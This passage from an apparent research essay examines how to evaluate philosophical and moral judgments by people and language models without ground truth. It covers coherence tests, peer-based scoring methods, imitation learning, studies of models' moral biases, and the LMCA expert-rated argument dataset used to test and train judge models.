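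Some direct evidence for this advice comes from questions that do have answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven language models' probabilities follow the law of total probability. In one kind of problem, a model reads reports from several sources, along with a record of how accurate each source has been. Say the model thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is careful, and that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If it answers 85% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent by 11 points. Potash asked each part of the question in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

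The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had contradictions of less than two points on average. Within every model, larger contradictions tended to go with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because when two routes to the same probability give different answers, at least one must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers contradicted each other badly, the one calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was usually the better one to trust because its average error was smaller.

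Some contradictions arose because a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question again. Averaging several answers would reduce these. Other contradictions remained when Potash reworded the question. Longer reasoning did not help much. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

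Even the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was much less accurate than it was coherent. Its answers contradicted each other by 0.08 on average, but missed the truth by 0.34. Potash measured both on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

In philosophy the difference could be far larger. A theist might give the existence of God a credence of 0.95 and adjust every related credence, such as those about miracles or life after death, to fit. An atheist might do the same starting from 0.05. Both could satisfy every constraint in ACCoRD, but on the existence of God, whoever is right would have a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other would have a score of about 0.90. Rewarding a model only for consistency would not favor the more accurate credences.

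### Scoring people against one another

Several methods replace the missing outcome with other people's answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec published one called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

For example, people might have to say whether the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia or Harrisburg. Suppose 40% answer Harrisburg, but respondents predicted on average that 20% would. (The method uses a geometric average.) The score for answering Harrisburg is the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.2, about 0.69, and the score for Philadelphia is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.8, about −0.29. Respondents earn further points for predicting the others' answers accurately. Harrisburg, the minority answer, is correct and gets the higher score. People who know that the capital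 is Harrisburg also know that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

The method is meant to encourage honest answers. A person's own opinion is slight evidence that the opinion is common, so they should expect it to be more common than others predict. This gives them a reason to report it. Under Prelec's assumptions, each person's best strategy is to answer honestly if everyone else does.

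*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the people running such a survey never need to learn the truth, so they could use it on almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. This is an advantage, but the method can reward a false answer just as easily. If 40% of people believed a false rumour and the average prediction was again 20%, the rumour would get the same high score as Harrisburg. The believers would know they were outnumbered, while other people wouldn't realize how far the rumour had spread. A surprisingly large minority of philosophers might have noticed something the majority had missed, or they might all have had the same persuasive teacher. And if all philosophers shared an error, none would give the correct answer, so it could not be surprisingly popular.

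Reciprocal scoring is simpler. The organizers divide good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If I expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, my best strategy is to do the same.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the incentive on ten questions that would resolve within weeks, on topics such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of expert forecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Scoring people against experts improved their forecasts almost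 as much as scoring them against actual outcomes. On a second measure, which took account of how uncertain people were, the group scored against experts did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy.

Karger and colleagues then asked two teams with strong records to estimate how many American lives each of 13 policies would save during the pandemic. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. This agreement is impressive, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government never adopted.

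The forecasters also predicted the actual number of deaths, which later became known, and their predictions were much too low. Their pooled median was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 died in the first nine months. Reciprocal scoring would not have penalized this error if the other team had made it too. A forecaster who suspected that the others were too optimistic would even have had a reason to report a number below their own estimate. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small.

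Karger and colleagues' method depends on choosing forecasters with good records on resolved questions, because those records make another group's opinion worth predicting. Philosophers have no such record on free will, so nobody can select them this way. A philosopher could also score well by looking up what colleagues said in the last survey.

Self-resolving prediction markets are meant to make the comparison with other people more informative. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one at a time, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast is used in place of the true answer, and most of the earlier participants earn or lose money according to whether they moved the forecast towards it. The last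 few receive a fixed fee, because they might otherwise be able to influence the forecast that determines their payment.

Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, I change it to 70%, and the market closes at 80%. My payment is 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. If the market had closed at 40%, I would have lost about 0.17. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The final forecaster's opinion can stand in for the truth because that person has seen everyone's forecasts and so has the information behind them.

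The proof assumes that each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's once the truth is fixed. Philosophers probably violate this assumption for the same reasons that they violate Condorcet's. Suppose 50 philosophers consider a false claim. Their common training makes each of them 60% likely to find it convincing, but they all treat their reactions as independent evidence that is right 60% of the time. On average, 30 will find the claim convincing and 20 will not. Each of the ten extra reactions multiplies the odds by 1.5, which together moves the forecast from 50% to about 98%. An honest philosopher who pushed the forecast back towards the truth would have lost money.

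Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test their design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The researchers running it paid traders according to final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the studies. But the traders had believed that the replications would determine their winnings, so the result is little evidence of how people trade when they know that only other people's opinions count.

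### Track records on questions that do resolve

Researchers could find out who is well calibrated on resolvable questions and trust those people more on unresolvable ones. Philip Tetlock's study of political specialists was discouraging, but his later work gives this idea some support. With Barbara Mellers, he led the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament with about 500 questions. According to the project's own figures, reported in *Two directions for research on forecasting*, its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four other teams.

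The best forecasters, known as superforecasters, seem to have a lasting skill. Karger and colleagues gave their ten questions to 17 superforecasters from the same tournament, who scored −0.87, while ordinary people with the same incentive scored −0.53. Effort may explain part of the difference, because the superforecasters typically spent more than two hours on the survey and the others about 40 minutes.

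But a good record on one kind of question does not guarantee good judgment on another. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers, including those from AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It also included shorter-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on these questions.

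The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters gave these results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If we treat each result as an event that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.77 and the experts' about 0.50. Someone who had said 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but they show that people with excellent records can share a large error when a subject is changing in ways they have not seen before.

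Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose combining the two approaches. Forecasters would earn reputations on questions with objective answers, then predict one another's judgments about matters that can't be scored objectively, such as long-range scenarios or how insightful an explanation is.

Philosophers could build similar records by giving probabilities that an experiment on case judgments will replicate, that someone will find an invalid step in a new argument, or that most readers will interpret a sentence in a certain way. If only 70% of the claims a philosopher was 90% sure of turned out to be true, readers might treat that philosopher's 90% confidence in physicalism as 70%.

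This correction assumes that the philosopher is equally overconfident about both kinds of question. Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise gives a reason to doubt that. The philosopher would also learn from each replication and each invalid step, and might soon become well calibrated about them while getting no feedback on physicalism. Researchers can test whether calibration carries over from oil prices to elections, or from one-year forecasts to ten-year ones, because these questions all eventually resolve, but they cannot test whether it carries over to physicalism.

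## What language models learn by imitating written philosophy

Language models are trained on what philosophers write about physicalism, though nobody can check how much confidence a philosopher should have in it. Pretraining gives a model no information about which views in that text are true.

Suppose the training data contain many similar discussions of the driver who sees a real barn among fakes. Of these, 70% conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn, 30% conclude that he does, and nothing earlier in the passages indicates which conclusion is coming. A model that gives these conclusions probabilities of 70% and 30% gets an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives 99% to "doesn't know" averages 1.39, and one that gives 99% to "knows" averages 3.23, even if "knows" is the right answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

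The proportions of views in the training text may not match what philosophers believe. Many papers discuss David Lewis's claim that countless other worlds exist, but few philosophers believe it. Textbooks explain refuted theories at length, and the data also include student essays and forum arguments. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out that models' outputs are mostly backward-looking, because they reflect the distribution of views in the training corpus.

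A model can learn more from written philosophy than how common each opinion is, because working out what follows from an author's premises helps it predict the author's next step. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) warns against assuming that a model trained to predict text can do nothing else. Such a model may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems as a by-product. But it also learns to continue bad arguments, so someone who wants good philosophy has to ask it for the right kind of text. They can ask for the kind that experts admire, though it may not be correct.

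*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) tested how closely a model could imitate one philosopher. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. They then asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to identify his answer among the five. The experts succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. GPT-3 is now very old, and current models could presumably imitate Dennett much better, but even a perfect imitation would repeat any mistakes he made about consciousness.

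### How a copy can beat the original

The best evidence that an imitator can surpass its sources is a study of clinicians that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether 861 patients, who had been independently diagnosed, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. He then tested both the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although he had fitted them to the clinicians' judgments rather than to the diagnoses.

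Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgment is noisy. A clinician who sees the same profile twice may give two different answers, perhaps because of tiredness or the influence of the previous patient. The formula captures how the clinician usually weighs the evidence and applies those weights the same way every time. A large later review by Karelaia and Hogarth supported both the result and this explanation.

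Averaging repeated judgments can cancel random errors, but not an error that every judgment shares. Suppose a patient's condition deserves a severity rating of 50, and a clinician who rates it four times gives 44, 58, 47 and 51. The ratings are off by 4.5 points on average, but their mean is exactly 50. Now suppose the clinician also has a mistaken theory that adds 10 points to every rating. The ratings become 54, 68, 57 and 61, with a mean of 60. That mean is off by 10 points, the same as the average error of a single rating, and a thousand more ratings would not help.

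Language models can benefit in a similar way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, with no board, rules or information about how good the players were. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1,000, and another from games by players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of around 1,500.

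They did this only when the researchers lowered a setting called the temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than its most probable option. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. The model then plays the best move 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and practically always near zero. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a model that only reproduces the proportions can never do better on average than its best source.

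If the other 60% of players all fall for the same trap, the vote favors the wrong move. The model then plays the best move only 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost never at temperatures near zero, so it plays worse than the average player it learned from.

A third chess model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A player rated 1,000 may play much like a 1,500 player who blunders at random, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players involves more than random blunders. They also say their experiment is evidence only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

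### Which errors philosophers share

Philosophers probably make many errors that differ from one philosopher to the next. One misreads Kant, another uses "possible" in two senses, and a third overlooks an objection that most people in the field know. A language model that imitates their writing could avoid most of these errors and so argue more cleanly than nearly any individual author.

A language model could also combine what different philosophers know. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat all its sources if each is right about one area and guesses at random about the others. For example, ten philosophers write about free will, but only one understands quantum theory. On a question about quantum theory with four possible answers, the other nine guess, so the right answer appears in about 32.5% of the texts and each wrong one in 22.5%. Sampling at a low temperature would pick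 out the right answer even though nobody had labelled the expert. But if the other nine repeat the same popular misunderstanding, the right answer appears in only 10% of the texts, and the model will learn the misunderstanding.

Philosophers' views on the large questions look more like the second case, because philosophers share teachers and reading. Oxford and Harvard, for example, produced opposite majorities on the analytic–synthetic distinction. A model trained mostly on one group's papers would presumably learn that group's view more firmly than many of its members held it. Also, a philosophical argument is much longer than a chess move, and choosing the most probable next word at every step is not the same as taking a vote among arguments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover reasoning.

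We know that Goldberg's formulas and the chess models improved on their sources because the formulas could be checked against the patients' diagnoses and the chess models played rated opponents. A language model might have surpassed philosophers in the same way without anyone being able to tell.

### Advice that people like

Researchers have instead asked people which answers they prefer. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people compare his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and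 thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

But some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after the release of their model, GPT-4. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a style example, and did not tell participants which advice was the model's. In direct comparisons, people chose the model's advice 57% of the time. Of the 17 participants who were academics or clergy with expertise in ethics, 11 made direct comparisons. They chose the model's advice 55.5% of the time, which could easily be chance with so few people.

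These results show that an imitator can write ethical advice that even people who know the subject find about as useful as a distinguished philosopher's. They are weak evidence of whether the advice is right, because participants rated its usefulness and had no answer key. Style may also have influenced their ratings. In a study by Aharoni and colleagues, people rated moral reasoning by ChatGPT-4 more highly than reasoning by undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the difference came from how the answers were written. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Philosophers' ratings of individual arguments, such as those in the LMCA dataset, come closer to measuring the quality of the reasoning.

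### Biases copied and biases added

If imitation passes on people's errors, models should judge thought experiments with the same biases as people, and to some extent they do. *A moral Turing test*, published in 2026, tested versions of the much older GPT-3.5 and found that they, like people, more readily approve of sacrificing someone when the act is impersonal, as in Switch, than when it is personal, as in Push.

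Models also have biases that people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models from 2024 or earlier. They worded the dilemmas in two ways, so that the same choice was "yes" in one wording and "no" in the other. For example, someone might ask whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, or whether to stay in the meeting and not help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

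The models also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. When helping others required a change, such as quitting a job, both the models and people chose to help about half the time. When helping required only carrying on as before, people still chose to help about half the time, but the models did so 99.25% of the time.

These biases seem to have come from chatbot tuning rather than from imitating people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with pretraining alone did not have them, but the version Meta had tuned to be a chatbot did. So a chatbot's poor verdict on a case may reflect an error that developers added while trying to make the model behave well, and not a flaw in the philosophical literature.

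More recent studies have found that verdicts also depend on details of presentation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate at which the models changed their verdicts when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The way of asking mattered most. The study had models explain before giving a verdict, follow instructions placed in a separate message, or respond to the story with no instructions, in which case another model sorted the responses into verdicts. The verdicts matched across all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

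Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, since a story told in the third person can suggest different facts. People's verdicts also depend on context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that each of three kinds of added context made people more willing to choose an action that broke a rule. But in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding emotional content reversed up to 20% of models' verdicts on whether an act was acceptable, while people's verdicts did not shift systematically. The effect was smaller in more capable models, so it may fade as models improve.

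A verdict that depends on which option comes first is harder to excuse, though professional philosophers also show order effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave five models two wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical cruelty, and asked which was worse. They tried to infer from the answers how each model ranked seven kinds of wrong. Each model was tested on six sets of examples, with each set presented in both orders. In 26 of the 30 sets, reversing the order changed either the ranking or the inconsistencies that prevented one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed in three of six sets.

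The inconsistency nearly vanished when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders. Four of the five models then had almost the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, which is also how most people rank them. The researchers call this an artifact of averaging, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Still, the models may have learned a moral ranking that they apply noisily, just as Goldberg's clinicians had a usual policy that was better than many of their individual judgments. Goldberg could compare the clinicians' policy with the patients' diagnoses, but nothing in this experiment shows whether the popular ranking is correct.

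Wasson and colleagues took each model's answer from the first token it would produce, before any reasoning. Models that reason first may well be more stable, so the results are better evidence about the answers language models give immediately than about those they can give after reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model when the study came out.

### Filling gaps from coherence

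An imitator might also correct errors in its sources by comparing them. If one text gives a poet's birth year as 1820 and several others describe a book the poet published in 1815, something is wrong, and dates in other texts will probably show what. A model can also fill gaps in its sources. If it has learned that whales are mammals and that mammals have lungs, it can infer that a certain whale has lungs without having read so. Both methods work because the facts about a poet or a whale constrain one another.

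Matthieu Queloz argued in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that this method depends on the truths in a subject forming a coherent system, in which each supports or implies others. Many philosophers doubt that truths about how to live form such a system. Isaiah Berlin, for example, held that liberty and equality are both genuine values, that they can conflict, and that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. On this view, a person may know that honesty and kindness both matter and still be unable to deduce whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. A model that has learned both values from its training data is in the same position. If it treats every tension in the data as a sign of error, it may also dismiss a real conflict between values.

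Queloz concludes that the less systematic truth is in these subjects, the harder it will be for models to make progress in them, and the more of their practical thinking people will have to do themselves. Utilitarians would deny that moral truth is unsystematic, because they think a single principle settles every moral question. If they are right, a model could in theory work out the answer about the dying man from that principle and the facts. But it would first need a reason other than orderliness to choose utilitarianism, since other systems are just as orderly.

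His argument also applies unevenly across philosophy. Logical truths are highly systematic, and so are facts about what a precise theory implies. A model that has read half the known objections to a theory of knowledge may be able to derive some of the rest. The method seems least promising for verdicts on hard moral cases, where philosophers would most like help.

### What philosophers don't publish

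Philosophers learn their subject partly by reading and partly by having other people criticize their arguments. A student presents an argument in a seminar, someone points out that the second premise is false, and the student tries to repair it and finds that the repair fails. A published paper may include only the last version of an argument and leave out the earlier ones that didn't work. It rarely mentions that the author spent a year defending the opposite view, or first suspected a problem when a colleague looked puzzled.

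The chess records were much more complete than a collection of philosophy papers. They contained all the bad moves as well as the good ones, along with the result of each game. Philosophy papers mostly contain arguments that their writers thought succeeded, and other philosophers dispute many of them.

Some of the correction reaches print. Journals publish replies, and replies to those replies. Reviews list a book's mistakes, philosophers such as Frank Jackson explain why they gave up an argument, and people on blogs and forums sometimes publicly abandon a bad idea within an afternoon. A model that has read thousands of these exchanges may learn a lot about how arguments fail. The written record is probably richest for mistakes that people can demonstrate to one another, such as invalid steps and misreadings.

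A student in a philosophy seminar finds out what is wrong with their own argument. In pretraining, a model reads about other people's mistakes, but its own output is corrected only on which words came next. A developer could have a trained model write a paper, then criticize and revise it eight times, which would create the drafts that published papers leave out. The revisions would improve the model's philosophy only if it could get feedback on which drafts were better.

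## Whether expert ratings of arguments can serve as a training signal

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that one draft argues for it better than another. Philosophy teachers rely on this when they give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject. If experts agree closely enough about the quality of arguments, their ratings could give a model some of the feedback that published philosophy lacks.

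LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of expert ratings of arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob can object either that it conflicts with people's intuitions about trolley cases or that it has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Although nobody can establish whether utilitarianism is true, people on both sides can agree that the trolley objection targets something more central to the theory and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, so it helps raters to see exactly what an argument is replying to.

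### Positions, critiques and seven ratings

Each item in LMCA pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. The 2025 paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the mind, politics and AI safety. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters give each critique seven scores, each from 0 to 1.

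| Rating | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of it is empty or irrelevant |
| Single issue | whether it concentrates on one problem |
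| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much confidence someone who started out convinced should lose because of the critique. If both are 0.5, that person should lose a quarter of their confidence. Only reasons count towards strength, so a critique of dualism that just reports that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of zero.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises about what is, which many philosophers consider impossible:

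1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The conclusion follows, and both premises seem to describe plain facts about Aunt Dahlia. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports what someone believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, just as a child can believe in ghosts when there are none. Another critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

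Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the bad critique 0.9. Its explanation repeated the critique's mistake of assuming that a premise about a moral belief has moral content. The critique is short and confident, and it sounds like a standard objection in the debate about "is" and "ought". A model that had learned mainly what good objections sound like could easily rate it too highly.

### How far the raters agreed

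Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and colleagues independently rated some of the same ones. To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers took a weighted average of the differences on each scale, with half the weight on the overall score, so identical ratings would give 0. The table compares three colleagues and GPT-5, the best model tested, with Cooper's first ratings.

| Rater | Critiques rated by both | Rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference on the same critiques |
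|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Each colleague was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though not by a huge margin.

The researchers also tested whether discussion could resolve their disagreements. Four of them rated the same 52 critiques, and two more people rated some. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only because of something in the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. Individual raters initially differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127. After the discussions they differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169.

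Some of this improvement was almost inevitable, because the final average is taken over the same people's final ratings, and people who talk for eight hours tend to converge whether or not they are right. Cooper's changes before the meetings are better evidence, because she rechecked most of her ratings without seeing anyone else's. This alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult language models' ratings, but felt that they helped much less than a second look. So a good deal of the original disagreement probably came from haste or misreading, which people can correct on their own.

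In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct came to agree closely on how strong the critique was, as the idea behind LMCA predicts.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, and it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed about how compelling the example is, which is a case judgment, and after seven ratings and eight hours of discussion they still had no way to check it.

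In August 2026 the team announced a larger version of LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and 2,140 ratings of those critiques. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Adding 0.2 to every one of a model's ratings would therefore not change its score. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. The best models were well below that, but the team loosely expected them to start approaching it within about a year.

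### Training a model to predict the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment from the same month that used LMCA to train a model instead of just testing one. The model was Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read a position and a critique, then rated the critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Skipping the reasoning made its ratings only slightly worse. The experimenters averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

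The experimenters drew a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating, and penalized the model for spreading its probability differently from the curve. If the expert gave a 4, the penalty is small for an answer of 5, which the expert might reasonably have given, and large for an answer of 9. Penalizing only the distance between the model's average and the expert's rating would be simpler, but the model could then avoid any penalty in this case by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 8.

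The main test was whether the model ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. When it reversed two critiques, its error was the difference between the expert's scores for them. Reversing critiques that the expert scored at 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques scored at 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02.

The experimenters split the data into training and test sets in five ways. In all five, training improved the model's rankings of critiques it had not seen, and overall it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. In one split, three passes through 343 training critiques reduced the average error from 0.111 to 0.076, while twelve passes through only 262 of them reduced it to 0.053.

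A few hundred ratings are far too few to teach philosophy. The model could probably already distinguish many good critiques from bad ones after pretraining, and training on the ratings taught it to use that ability when asked for a score.

Most of the gain came from weak critiques, especially those written by language models. In one test set, the expert had scored 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below. Before training, the model gave these an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at least 0.9. After training, it scored none of them that high. For 42 equally weak critiques by people, the share scored at least 0.9 fell from 10% to zero.

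This result could be less impressive than it sounds, because a judge could do well by recognizing who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues had warned in the 2025 paper that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test for this, the experimenters reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded versions and gave them almost the same ratings as the originals. In Mandarin it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions, possibly because the experimenters stopped training too early. In the division where they trained for longer, the error in Mandarin fell from 0.098 to 0.055.

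So the model had not simply memorized phrases. It might still be using other shortcuts, because rewording or translating a critique doesn't change its level of detail or the order of its points. A harder test would be to write bad arguments in the experts' concrete, painstaking style and good ones in the smooth, vague style of a weak chatbot, and see which the model preferred.

### Judging research proposals

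Experts agree much less about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

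Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done far worse on the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. Part of the trouble was that, on those 18 pairs, models often preferred the proposal that answered the question better. That habit is useful elsewhere, but the scoring guide warned against focusing on how well a proposal answered the question. Models also changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

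The human results give reason to be cautious about relying on discussion. Before talking, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons. The LMCA raters measured their agreement with people who had attended the same meetings. Comparing raters with outsiders, as Baig and colleagues did, is a much better test, because two people can easily talk each other into a mistake.

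The gap between people and models may be partly due to the method. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that only the researchers had discussed their judgments. One of its creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so experts with more time might do better than 77%.

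Models do much better when their research choices produce results they can learn from. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed one AI experiment after another, and a separate AI system ran each one and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts while using less than half as much computing power for the experiments. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account of feedback.

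### Whose judgment the ratings contain

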